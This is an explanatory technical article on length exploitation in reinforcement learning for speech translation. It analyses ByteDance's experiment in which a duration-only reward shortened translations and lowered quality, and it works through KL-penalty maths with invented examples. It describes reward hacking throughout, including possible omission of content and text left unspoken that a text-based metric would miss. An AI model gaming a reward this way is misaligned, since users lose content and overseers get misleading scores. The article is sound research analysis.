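# Length exploitation in reinforcement learning for text and speech generation

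## Training a generator to meet a length or time limit

Length exploitation occurs when a text or speech generator, trained with reinforcement learning to stay within a length or time limit, meets the limit by leaving out content that its task requires. The problem matters for systems that dub films, interpret live speech, summarise documents or reason through problems in text. ByteDance's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025), a technical report on a live speech translator, describes the clearest published case. Training on a reward for duration alone shortened the translated speech by about a third, and translation quality also fell.

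In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without needing a correct output in advance. The method suits properties such as speaking time, because a program can measure them in a finished output, but ordinary training, in which a model imitates examples token by token, does not optimise them directly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *DuraS2ST* for adding reinforcement learning to a speech translator that had already learned from 440,705 examples with matched durations.

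### Policies and rewards

A language model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a speech model, a short unit of sound. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

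The policy $\pi$ is the generating model, which assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ for a given input $x$. A reward $R(x,y)$ is a number that scores an output, usually as a whole. Training tries to raise the average reward of the policy's outputs.

The designers of a translator want speech that is faithful, natural and on time, but no formula computes that, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score used in place of what they want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses $R$ for the true reward and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy. Only $\tilde{R}$ enters training. A duration reward is one such proxy. A program computes it from how long the output lasts when spoken, or from a substitute measure such as the syllable count. Designers often pair it with a quality reward, which scores how well the output preserves the meaning of the source.

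### One round of training

Several of the systems in this field use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. For each input, the current policy produces a group of outputs: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the translator that Deng and colleagues trained. A program scores each output. The procedure then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

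$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of output $i$. If four translations of one sentence score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the tokens of the last two translations more probable and those of the first two less probable, and a cap limits how far one update can move the policy. The next round begins with new outputs.

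In the basic method, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so if a translation scores well because of one good phrase, training also reinforces all its other words. The advantage depends only on how the output's score compares with the others in its group. If all the outputs score the same, every advantage is zero, and as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its outputs were wrong.

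Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that ByteDance used for its live translator, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction instead of the group average.

### The KL penalty

A policy that chases a proxy can drift into strange outputs that happen to score well. Most training set-ups therefore include a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference model. The reference model is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With the penalty, training maximises

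$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\tilde{R}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the inputs. In words: for each output, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the output has become, then average over what the trained policy now produces. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. If an output had a probability of 0.01 under the reference model and has 0.5 under the trained policy, it has become 50 times more probable and contributes 0.5 × log 50, or about 2, to the sum. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward each unit of divergence costs.

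The choice of $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and Deng and colleagues to 0.001. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HOMURA*, a study of translation for dubbing and subtitles, set it to zero, which removes the penalty for diverging from the reference model. ByteDance's team adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell below. The team did this because sequences of mixed text and audio tokens are long, so divergence accumulates and becomes harder to control. These coefficients alone do not show which systems were most tightly constrained, because the size of the rewards also matters. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it.

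### Why outputs have limits

Dubbed speech has to fit video that was edited for another language. If a translated line is too long, the voice continues after the actor's mouth has closed or overlaps with the next speaker. In live translation the delay accumulates, so a system whose speech lasts 10% longer than the speaker's will be a minute behind after ten minutes of continuous talk. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* lists this "translated speech inflation" as one of the long-standing problems of automatic interpreting.

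Limiting the length of a model's reasoning before it answers saves computing time and shortens the user's wait. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained one model with standard GRPO and another with a reward that takes length into account. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first averaged 12,885 tokens and scored 41.0, while the second averaged 8,760 tokens and scored 44.0, so at least some of the first model's text was unnecessary.

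Translators have considerable freedom over length. Deng and colleagues give the example of the Chinese sentence "你说得对", which has four syllables and can be translated as "You're right", with two, or "I think you are absolutely right about that", with twelve. Both translations are acceptable in many conversations, but the second takes several times as long to say. Large language models tend to produce long translations by default. Cui and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to read four leading models' English translations of Chinese video clips, and the typical result ran 32% over the time budget, which is the time available for the output, usually the duration of the source speech.

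The engineering literature tends to treat the question of how strictly a dub must keep to its time budget as more settled than it is. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) studied professionally dubbed television series from Amazon, using about 36 hours of aligned English, German and Spanish material. It measured overlap by dividing the time when both the original actor and the dubbing actor were speaking by the time when at least one of them was. A perfect match would score 1, but the average was 0.66, and lines spoken with the actor's mouth in view scored only slightly higher than those spoken off screen (0.68 against 0.66). A reward that requires an exact fit is therefore stricter than professional practice.

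### What counts as length

Characters are the easiest unit to count, and one line of research aims for translations within 10% of the source's character count. But character count is a poor guide to duration. In the professional dubs, Brannon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the ratio of character counts and the ratio of durations, and more than two thirds of the on-screen lines fell outside the 10% limit. Word counts did no better, with a correlation of 0.52, which is unsurprising because "a" and "responsibility" each count as one word. *Jointly Optimizing Translations and Speech Timing to Improve Isochrony in Automatic Dubbing* (2023) adds that characters, words and syllables can each take different amounts of time in different languages. That study uses a model to predict durations for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

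A phoneme count leaves out pauses, tempo and the difference between a drawn-out vowel and a quick consonant. But phoneme counts correlate between original lines and their dubs about as strongly as durations do. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared original lines with professional dubs in three language pairs and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.89 for phoneme counts and 0.88 to 0.89 for durations.

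Syllable count has the best direct evidence as a predictor of spoken duration. Cui and colleagues ran English translations through nine configurations of speech synthesisers and found that syllable count correlated with measured duration at 0.89 to 0.98. Syllable count combined with the number of commas, full stops and question marks, which stand for pauses, explained 93 to 96% of the variation in duration. Synthetic voices keep a steadier pace than actors, so these measures probably predict duration less accurately when a human will speak the line. A syllable budget also needs to be adjusted between languages, since Mandarin speakers average 5.18 syllables a second and Spanish speakers 7.82.

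Speech models allow length to be measured more directly. Deng and colleagues compare the number of audio tokens in the output with a target number, and ByteDance's duration reward uses the seconds of generated speech. Both measures reflect pauses and tempo, which text-based counts miss. They don't account for wording, since a second of audio may contain six syllables or nine, and a complete sentence or half of one. Text tokens, the usual unit for reasoning models, track the amount of computation well but speaking time only loosely.

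### Three ways to shorten speech

A spoken output can become shorter through condensation, which expresses the essential meaning in fewer words or syllables; through omission, which leaves out part of the source's meaning; or through faster speech. For example, the translation "The committee has decided to postpone the vote to Friday because two members are unwell" has 24 syllables. It lasts four seconds at six syllables a second, the highest rate that Cui and colleagues treat as comfortable for English listeners. Suppose the time limit is 2.7 seconds.

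| Method | What the listener hears | Syllables | Syllables per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | The committee put the vote off to Friday: two members are ill. | 16 | 6 |
| Omission | The committee has decided to postpone the vote to Friday. | 16 | 6 |
| Faster speech | The committee has decided to postpone the vote to Friday because two members are unwell. | 24 | 9 |

All three versions fill the slot, so a reward computed from seconds gives them equal scores. A reward computed from syllables gives the third a lower score, but only a check on meaning can distinguish the first from the second.

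Cui and colleagues give a real example, a 29-syllable Chinese sentence telling viewers that they need not have read the original book and should go ahead and enjoy the story. A direct English translation took 36 syllables. Cutting it off at the time budget left 26 syllables, and the sentence stopped before it named what viewers should experience. Their trained system produced a complete translation in 24 syllables. This is only one example, chosen by the researchers, but it shows that a faithful translation need not be longer than a truncated one.

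Speeding up or slowing down finished audio can distort its rhythm and the character of the speaker's voice, as Deng and colleagues note. Human dubbers seem to avoid changing their pace. Brannon and colleagues found that speaking rates varied less in the dubs than in the originals, and concluded that dubbers would rather depart from the original timing than speak faster or slower.

### Length exploitation and length inflation

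Length exploitation means meeting a length or duration reward by dropping content the task requires. Dropping other material is condensation, which the designers hoped for. An interpreter can skip the speaker's "um" and "you know" without losing anything listeners need, and a summariser has to leave out most of a document. To show exploitation, a study therefore needs evidence about content as well as a measurement of length. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to exploit the reward, since training raises the probability of whatever scores well.

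Chat models tend in the opposite direction, toward longer responses. Developers commonly train them on a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between answers. People tend to rate longer answers higher, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models pick up that pattern and responses grow as training proceeds. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gain that chat models usually get from this kind of training.

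*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO itself artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. A likely cause is that the original formula averages each output's contribution over its tokens, so a long wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

Li and colleagues call this growth length inflation. Like length exploitation, it raises the score without improving the work, but it does so by making outputs longer instead of shorter. The usual remedy is a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens in the output, and it also creates the conditions for length exploitation. When Li and colleagues simply subtracted such a penalty from the task reward, outputs shrank quickly and task performance dropped at every penalty strength they tried. They attribute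 this to the separate length term, which rewards extreme brevity whether or not the task succeeds.

When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model with a length penalty, its answers became shorter and more confident in tone, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged. This result is related to length exploitation but is not an example of it, because the fault was wrong answers rather than missing content. It does show that a length penalty can damage something it does not measure, in this case accuracy.

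## The experiment with a duration reward alone

Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 translates between Chinese and English while the speaker is still talking, and it speaks the translation in a copy of the speaker's voice. Its developers at ByteDance included a duration reward in its reinforcement learning so that the translated speech would keep pace with the speaker. When they trained a version of the model on that reward alone, it produced the shorter, worse translations described earlier. The team calls this reward hacking, the general term for raising a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

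### The system and its rewards

The system is a single language model that takes in and produces sound. The team started from a text model, attached a network that converts audio into a form the model can process, and continued training on nearly 100 billion tokens of tasks such as transcription and speech synthesis. They then fine-tuned the model on translations annotated by people. ByteDance Seed explains in its release announcement, *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025), that this model already translated well but responded more slowly than professional interpreters. Reinforcement learning cut the delay by more than 20%.

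Speech reaches the model in short chunks. After each chunk, the model either stays silent or produces the next piece of the translation as audio tokens, usually with text tokens alongside. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* scores each chunk against a reference translation divided in the same way. Where the reference is silent, the model earns a reward for staying silent. Where the reference has content, the reward is a weighted sum of four scores, for saying something, translation quality, keeping to time and correct formatting. A second stage of training adds rewards computed over the whole output.

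In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) independently tested the released system on five English conference talks of about ten minutes each. The Japanese translation of a sentence typically lasted up to three seconds longer than the original, and the delay grew to more than 200 seconds near the end of a talk. Chinese translations were mostly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds shorter than the original sentences, and the delay stayed small.

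### The Time Compliance Reward

The part of the reward that concerns timing is called the Time Compliance Reward. For each chunk, the team defines it as

$$r^{c} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\max\left(0,\ \frac{T}{T^{*}} - 1\right),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

$T$ is the duration of the model's speech, and $T^{*}$ is the duration of the reference translation's speech. The clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the tolerance, but the definition doesn't give its value. The reward falls to 0 when the output is longer than the reference by a fraction $c$, and to −1 when it is longer by twice that. The following table assumes a reference of four seconds and a $c$ of 0.5.

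| Output | Duration (s) | $T/T^{*}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as long | 12 | 3 | −1 |
| 50% too long | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20% too long | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Exact | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as long | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing $c$ would change the rewards for the 20% and 50% overruns, but the last three outputs receive a reward of 1 for any value of $c$. When an output is shorter than the reference, $T/T^{*} - 1$ is negative, and the max function replaces it with zero.

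ByteDance's team describes the reward as encouraging durations that "match the reference durations", but the printed formula penalises only speech that is too long. By contrast, Deng and colleagues' duration reward falls as the output gets longer or shorter than its target, and a silent output gets the lowest possible score. ByteDance's code may differ from the printed formula, but a large fall in duration is easier to explain if short outputs are not penalised.

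The target duration is also unclear. The formula uses the duration of the reference translation, but the team's discussion of the results refers to the duration of the source speech. The two durations can differ considerably, since a human translator may need more or less time than the original speaker.

### What happened in training

The experiment compares the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning with a version trained on the duration reward alone and a version trained on both the duration reward and a quality reward. The team measured total tokens and total seconds of speech on its own test sets. It scored quality from 0 to 100 with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference translation.

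| Direction and training | Tokens | Audio (s) | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, fine-tuned only | 113,000 | 9,340 | 56.36 |
| Chinese to English, duration reward | 97,000 | 6,350 | 48.31 |
| Chinese to English, duration and quality rewards | 114,000 | 8,010 | 55.60 |
| English to Chinese, fine-tuned only | 23,000 | 2,080 | 58.00 |
| English to Chinese, duration reward | 21,000 | 1,330 | 46.43 |
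| English to Chinese, duration and quality rewards | 24,000 | 1,760 | 58.07 |

With the duration reward alone, the speech became 32% shorter in English and 36% shorter in Chinese, and BLEURT fell by 8.05 points in English and 11.57 in Chinese. The team used a KL penalty to tie the policy to the reference model, along with other measures to stabilise training, but at the strength they chose, the penalty did not prevent the drop in BLEURT.

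The test sets are in-house, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. The Chinese set is also small, as the fine-tuned model's translations into Chinese last about 35 minutes in total. The team reports no repeated training runs. Chance is still unlikely to explain falls this large, because three other versions of the model stayed within two BLEURT points of one another in each translation direction in a separate comparison of reward designs, including one in which a latency reward reduced quality somewhat.

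The team says the model "successfully aligns" its speech with the source audio, but readers cannot check this because the table gives no source or reference durations. If the shortened speech matched the target exactly, the fine-tuned model's speech must have been 47% too long in English and 56% too long in Chinese. The general-purpose models that Cui and colleagues tested typically overran by only 32%, so the duration-only model seems likely to have cut its speech further than the target required, though this cannot be confirmed from the published figures.

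### Fewer tokens and fewer seconds per token

Total duration is the number of tokens multiplied by the average number of seconds per token, so we can use the team's totals to roughly separate the effect of cutting text from the effect of changes in delivery. In the Chinese-to-English direction, the duration-only model produced 14.2% fewer tokens and spent 20.8% less time on each, which together give the 32% fall in total duration (0.858 × 0.792 ≈ 0.680).

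| Direction and training | Tokens | Seconds per token | Audio | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, duration reward | −14% | −21% | −32% | −8.05 |
| English to Chinese, duration reward | −9% | −30% | −36% | −11.57 |
| Chinese to English, duration and quality rewards | +1% | −15% | −14% | −0.76 |
| English to Chinese, duration and quality rewards | +4% | −19% | −15% | +0.07 |

Most of the shortening comes from the delivery rather than from cutting text. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give a fair way to divide the total between them. By this measure, fewer tokens account for about 40% of the fall in duration in English and 20% in Chinese. The team summarizes the result as a 35% fall in duration and a 15% fall in tokens in both directions, which obscures the difference between the languages.

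Rounding makes the Chinese figures less certain. If the token counts were rounded to the nearest thousand, the true fall in Chinese tokens could be from 4% to 13%, compared with 13% to 15% in English. Text still accounts for the smaller part at either extreme. BLEURT also still fell more in the direction where the text fell less, which is hard to explain by missing text alone.

More seriously, it is unclear what the team counted. The table's caption refers to all generated tokens, but the discussion refers to text tokens. The fine-tuned model's totals equal 12 tokens per second of English speech and 11 per second of Chinese. Ordinary text tokens are much less frequent. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports an average of 3.32 per second for 960 hours of English recordings, using the tokeniser of the Qwen3 language model. The team's figures are closer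 to the rate of individual speech sounds, which *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) puts at roughly 10 to 12 per second for English speakers.

If the team counted speech sounds, the separation stands as calculated. But the count may include something other than the translation's text, and two possibilities would change the result in opposite directions:

- The count may include audio tokens. In a typical speech model each audio token covers a fixed stretch of time, so their number would have fallen by about a third along with the duration. The text must then have shrunk by less than the total did, that is, by less than 14% in English and 9% in Chinese.
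- It may include a transcript of the source, which ByteDance Seed lists among the system's possible outputs. If half the tokens belonged to a transcript that training left unchanged, the English translation itself shrank by 28%, and cut text would explain most of the shortening in that direction.

### Did the model omit content?

The team concludes that the duration-only model met its time limit by "omitting substantial semantic content". They give no examples of its translations, so their evidence is the drops in token count and BLEURT. The audio could also have become shorter because the model spoke faster, shortened its pauses, or left some of the text it wrote unspoken. Whether any of these changes could have lowered BLEURT too depends on how the team computed it.

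BLEURT compares written texts. The team could have applied it to the text that the model writes as it translates, or to a speech recogniser's transcript of the model's speech. The choice affects the score. On a separate set of sentence-level tests, the finished system scored 64.9 from text and 60.7 from speech when translating into English, and 62.0 and 57.6 when translating into Chinese.

The BLEURT scores in the table were probably computed on text, although the table does not specify the method. The model trained with both rewards scored 55.60 and 58.07, and a later table in *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* lists the same scores for the finished system, next to a human rating called VIP ("valid information proportion"). In the main results, the team uses VIP for text output and a different rating, SVIP, for speech.

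In that case, faster speech, lost pauses and unspoken text cannot explain the lower scores, because none of them changes the written translation. The translation must have become worse, or at least less like the reference. Some of the drop could be harmless, since a good condensed translation may also be worded differently from the reference.

A crude calculation suggests how much of the rest omission could explain. If the model dropped whole sentences, each missing sentence scored zero, and the others kept their quality, losing 14.2% of the text would lower the Chinese-to-English score by 8.0 points, almost exactly the observed fall. For English to Chinese, losing 8.7% would lower the score by only 5.0 points, less than half of the observed 11.57. Even a 13% loss, about the most that rounding allows, would explain only 7.4. BLEURT points may not be equivalent in the two languages, and a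 short omission can damage a sentence out of proportion to its length. But a model trained on the duration reward alone gets no reward for translating correctly, so the remaining Chinese text may also have become less accurate.

If the team did score transcribed speech, faster delivery becomes a more plausible alternative to omission as the explanation for the drop in BLEURT. The duration-only model produced 26% more tokens per second than the fine-tuned model in English, and 43% more in Chinese. A recogniser may wrongly transcribe speech that is much faster than usual, and each error would lower the score of a complete translation. BLEURT fell more in Chinese, where delivery sped up more, which fits this explanation better than omission.

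A more benign possible explanation for the time saved is that the model shortened its pauses. A live interpreter has to pause while waiting for the speaker, and the team's total for speech may include that silence. If shorter pauses alone explain the change in seconds per token, silence must have made up at least 21% of the fine-tuned model's English audio and 30% of its Chinese audio. The published totals do not separate speech from silence. Removing pauses might make a translation tiring to follow, but it would not remove any content.

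Unspoken text is the most worrying of the alternatives, because a score computed from text would miss it. The model produces text and audio in one sequence, and the duration reward measures only the audio, so a model could earn the reward by writing a phrase and never saying it. The number of text tokens would stay about the same while the audio got shorter, which is broadly what happened. If the model did leave text unspoken, the listener would lose more of the content than BLEURT indicates.

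Written and spoken output can also diverge in other speech translators. Deng and colleagues scored both kinds of output with BLEU, which is based on the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference. When translating English into Chinese, the general speech model Kimi-Audio scored 27.65 on its text but only 19.13 on its transcribed speech. Unspoken words could cause such a gap, but so could unclear pronunciation, speech that strays from the text and speech recognition errors. The gap for Deng and colleagues' own translator was about one point after reinforcement learning.

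Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison for ByteDance's released system, which returns text and speech separately. They transcribed the Chinese speech and found a character error rate of 4.5% against the system's own text, or 5.5% with a second recogniser. The released system therefore seems to speak nearly all the Chinese text it writes. The comparison did not cover the duration-only model, which ByteDance trained for the experiment, and ByteDance's published results do not include one for that model. Making the same comparison for it, and printing a few dozen of its outputs beside their sources, would answer most of the questions about omission.

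The team is probably right that the model left out some content. Its output contained fewer tokens in both translation directions, and the quality scores fell much further than ordinary variation between versions would explain. The table gives weaker support for calling the omissions "substantial", since most of the saved time seems to have come from how the speech was delivered, and mistranslation may account for part of the drop in quality.

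### Adding a quality reward

To remedy this, the team also trained on a quality reward, which measures how close the model's translation of each chunk is to the reference translation. The team calls this reward "adversarial" because it counteracts the duration reward. A silent chunk still earns the full duration reward but now loses the quality reward.

How well this works depends on the weights. Take the four-second reference from the earlier example, with $c$ at 0.5, and suppose that a full translation lasts 4.8 seconds and scores 0.8 for quality. A version that omits a clause takes three seconds and scores 0.5. A condensed version takes four seconds and scores 0.75. With equal weights, the totals are as follows:

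| Translation | Quality | Timing | Sum, equal weights | Sum, quality counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| With omission | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Condensed | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The condensed translation scores highest under both weightings. But if the model never produces it during training, equal weights favour the translation with the omission over the full one, and the quality reward doesn't serve its main purpose. Counting quality twice makes the full translation score higher than the one with the omission.

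In ByteDance's experiment, the combination worked well by the team's measures. The number of tokens returned to slightly above its original level. BLEURT changed little, finishing 0.76 points below the fine-tuned model in English and 0.07 above it in Chinese. The speech was still 14% shorter in English and 15% shorter in Chinese than before reinforcement learning, a little over two fifths of the reduction that the duration reward alone had produced.

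The remaining reduction in duration came entirely from fewer seconds per token, not fewer tokens. Seconds per token fell by 15% in English and 19% in Chinese. The model either spoke faster, paused less, or left some text unspoken. If the team computed the quality reward from text, as it probably did with BLEURT, the reward constrained the written translation but not how the model spoke it.

Human ratings suggest that the finished system was no worse for listeners overall. For Chinese to English, interpreters rated its text at 79.5, compared with 75.1 for the fine-tuned model, and its speech at 67.8, compared with 66.6. The speech rating covers accuracy, speaking rate, pronunciation, fluency and delay. Reinforcement learning had reduced the delay, and this improvement could have hidden somewhat worse delivery of the speech. Worse delivery may be one reason the speech rating rose less than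 the text rating.

The experiment is also probably not a clean test of the quality reward. The BLEURT scores of the model trained with both rewards match those of the finished system to two decimal places in both directions, so the two are probably the same model. But the team trained the finished system in two stages with its full set of rewards, including one for producing speech whenever the reference contains speech, which also discourages silence. If the models are the same, the comparison shows that the full set of rewards prevented the loss of quality, and the quality reward is only the most plausible cause. To isolate its effect, the team would need to add the quality reward to the duration reward and leave everything else unchanged.

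## Why a duration reward favours cutting content

ByteDance's duration-only model trained under a KL penalty, and its translations still became shorter and worse. A short formula helps explain why. It gives the output probabilities of the one policy that scores best for a given reward, reference model and penalty strength. With a duration reward alone, a well-condensed translation and one that breaks off halfway earn the same reward if both fit the time limit. The trained policy then produces more often whichever of the two the reference model produces more often.

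### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single input, training looks for the output probabilities that give the highest average reward after the KL penalty. These probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

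$$\tilde{R}(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every output, they only affect the overall scale, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy gives each output a probability equal to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/$\beta$) and divided by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this maximum is unique. In physics, the same formula is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a duration reward provides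 evidence only about length.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs, which removes $Z$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{\tilde{R}(y_1) - \tilde{R}(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is small, a slight difference in reward greatly changes the relative probability of two outputs. At 0.001, the value that Deng and colleagues used for their speech translator, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by about 10<sup>43</sup>. When two outputs earn the same reward, however, the last term is zero, and their probability ratio matches the reference model's whatever the value of $\beta$.

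Real training only approximates this optimum. PPO and GRPO maximise substitutes for the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that some implementations of the KL penalty do not produce the intended updates. Training also stops after a limited number of steps. The formula therefore shows where the objective leads, but its exact percentages are not forecasts. If $\beta$ is zero, as in *HOMURA*, the formula does not identify a single best policy, because every policy that always earns the top reward is equally good. The course of training then determines which one emerges.

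### A worked example

Suppose a sentence has a time limit of 5 seconds, the reward is ByteDance's Time Compliance Reward with $c = 0.5$, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model has four possible outputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Output | Duration (s) | Duration reward | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 0.6 | 70% | 4% |
| Condensed | 4.8 | 1 | 10% | 32% |
| Truncated | 3.2 | 1 | 15% | 48% |
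| Silent | 0 | 1 | 5% | 16% |

The full translation is 20% too long and loses 0.4 of its reward, so its reference probability is multiplied by e<sup>6</sup> (about 403), and the other three by e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,026). The products are 282, 2,203, 3,304 and 1,101, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

The duration reward makes the condensed translation about three times as likely, but it also makes truncation and silence more likely by exactly the same factor. Outputs with missing content rise from 20% to 64% of the total. The average duration falls from 5.2 seconds to 3.3, well under the limit, even though being under it earns no extra reward. The average falls this far because some of the outputs that fit are much too short.

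If the reference model instead truncated only 1.5% of the time, fell silent 0.5% of the time and still condensed 10% of the time, the same reward would lead to 73% condensed translations and only 15% with missing content. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the reference model produces incomplete translations, and ByteDance has not published this rate for its own model.

Older translation systems tended to stop too soon. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports that the most probable output was often very short or empty, although the training data contained no empty translations. One cause was label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the model's confidence in each correct token, and these reductions add up over a long sentence. Another was that translations of every length ended with the same, very common end marker. These findings make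 it plausible that a speech model gives silence a non-zero probability, but they do not show how large that probability is, because the most probable output can still be rare among millions of alternatives and the findings predate today's speech models.

### Three shapes of duration reward

The Time Compliance Reward, as printed, penalises only outputs that are too long. Designers could instead penalise every second of output, or reward only durations close to a target. The table shows all three rewards for the same four outputs, again with $\beta$ at 0.1.

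| Reward | Full | Condensed | Truncated | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 70% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| One-sided limit of 5 s | 4% | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| Deduction of 0.1 per second | 3% | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| 1 for 4.5 to 5.5 s, otherwise 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a one-sided limit, lowering $\beta$ removes the remaining overlong outputs and leaves the others in their original proportions. The policy approaches the reference model restricted to outputs within the limit, which here means 33% condensed, 50% truncated and 17% silent. This mixture has the smallest divergence from the reference model of any policy that never exceeds the limit: log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. A policy that always condensed would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Because the reference model rarely condenses, the KL penalty discourages consistent condensing, which is the behaviour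 the designers want.

A reward that deducts for every second keeps rising as outputs get shorter, however short they already are. In the example, each second removed multiplies an output's odds by e, or about 2.7, and the policy puts most of its probability on silence. As $\beta$ falls further, the policy comes closer to always producing the shortest output that the reference model can produce.

Adding a quality reward does not entirely remove the pressure to cut content. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), a study of reasoning models, analyses a reward equal to accuracy minus a fixed penalty per token. This reward is highest at the length where one more token would raise accuracy by exactly the penalty, so the model stops while more tokens would still improve its accuracy. A translator penalised for each second of speech would similarly drop any detail that raised the quality score by less than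 the penalty for the time needed to say it. This is a fault only if the designers have set the penalty higher than the value to listeners of the time saved.

A two-sided band eliminates both silence and the 3.2-second fragment. It favours the condensed translation in the table only because the other three outputs are the wrong length. Suppose the reference model is also 10% likely to omit a clause and stretch the remaining words to 4.8 seconds. That output earns the same reward as the condensed translation, and the two end up equally likely. Some dubbing systems use this kind of band, which restricts the length of the output but not its content.

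### Adding a quality score

A quality reward added to the one-sided limit might score the full translation 1.0, the condensed one 0.9, the truncated one 0.4 and silence 0. The total rewards would then be 1.6, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.0. This puts the truncated output 0.5 behind the condensed one, which divides its relative odds by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. The first row below shows the result, and the others show results under less favourable conditions.

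| Conditions | Full | Condensed | Truncated | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and quality rewards | 26% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
| Reference model condenses 1% of the time, not 10% | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Truncated translation scores 0.8 for quality, not 0.4 | 18% | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| Both of these changes | 38% | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| Quality reward has a quarter of its weight | 10% | 61% | 26% | 3% |

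In the second row, condensed translations are rare, and the reference model produces full translations 79% of the time instead. The trained policy still mostly produces full translations, which exceed the time limit. Accurate scoring therefore preserves the content but cannot make rare condensed translations common. In the third row, the quality metric barely penalises missing content, and more than a quarter of outputs are truncated. When condensed translations are rare and the metric is also weak, truncation becomes the most common result, even though the condensed translation still has the highest reward.

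GX-Chen and colleagues' ratio gives the exact condition. For the condensed translation to become more common than the truncated one, its lead in reward must exceed

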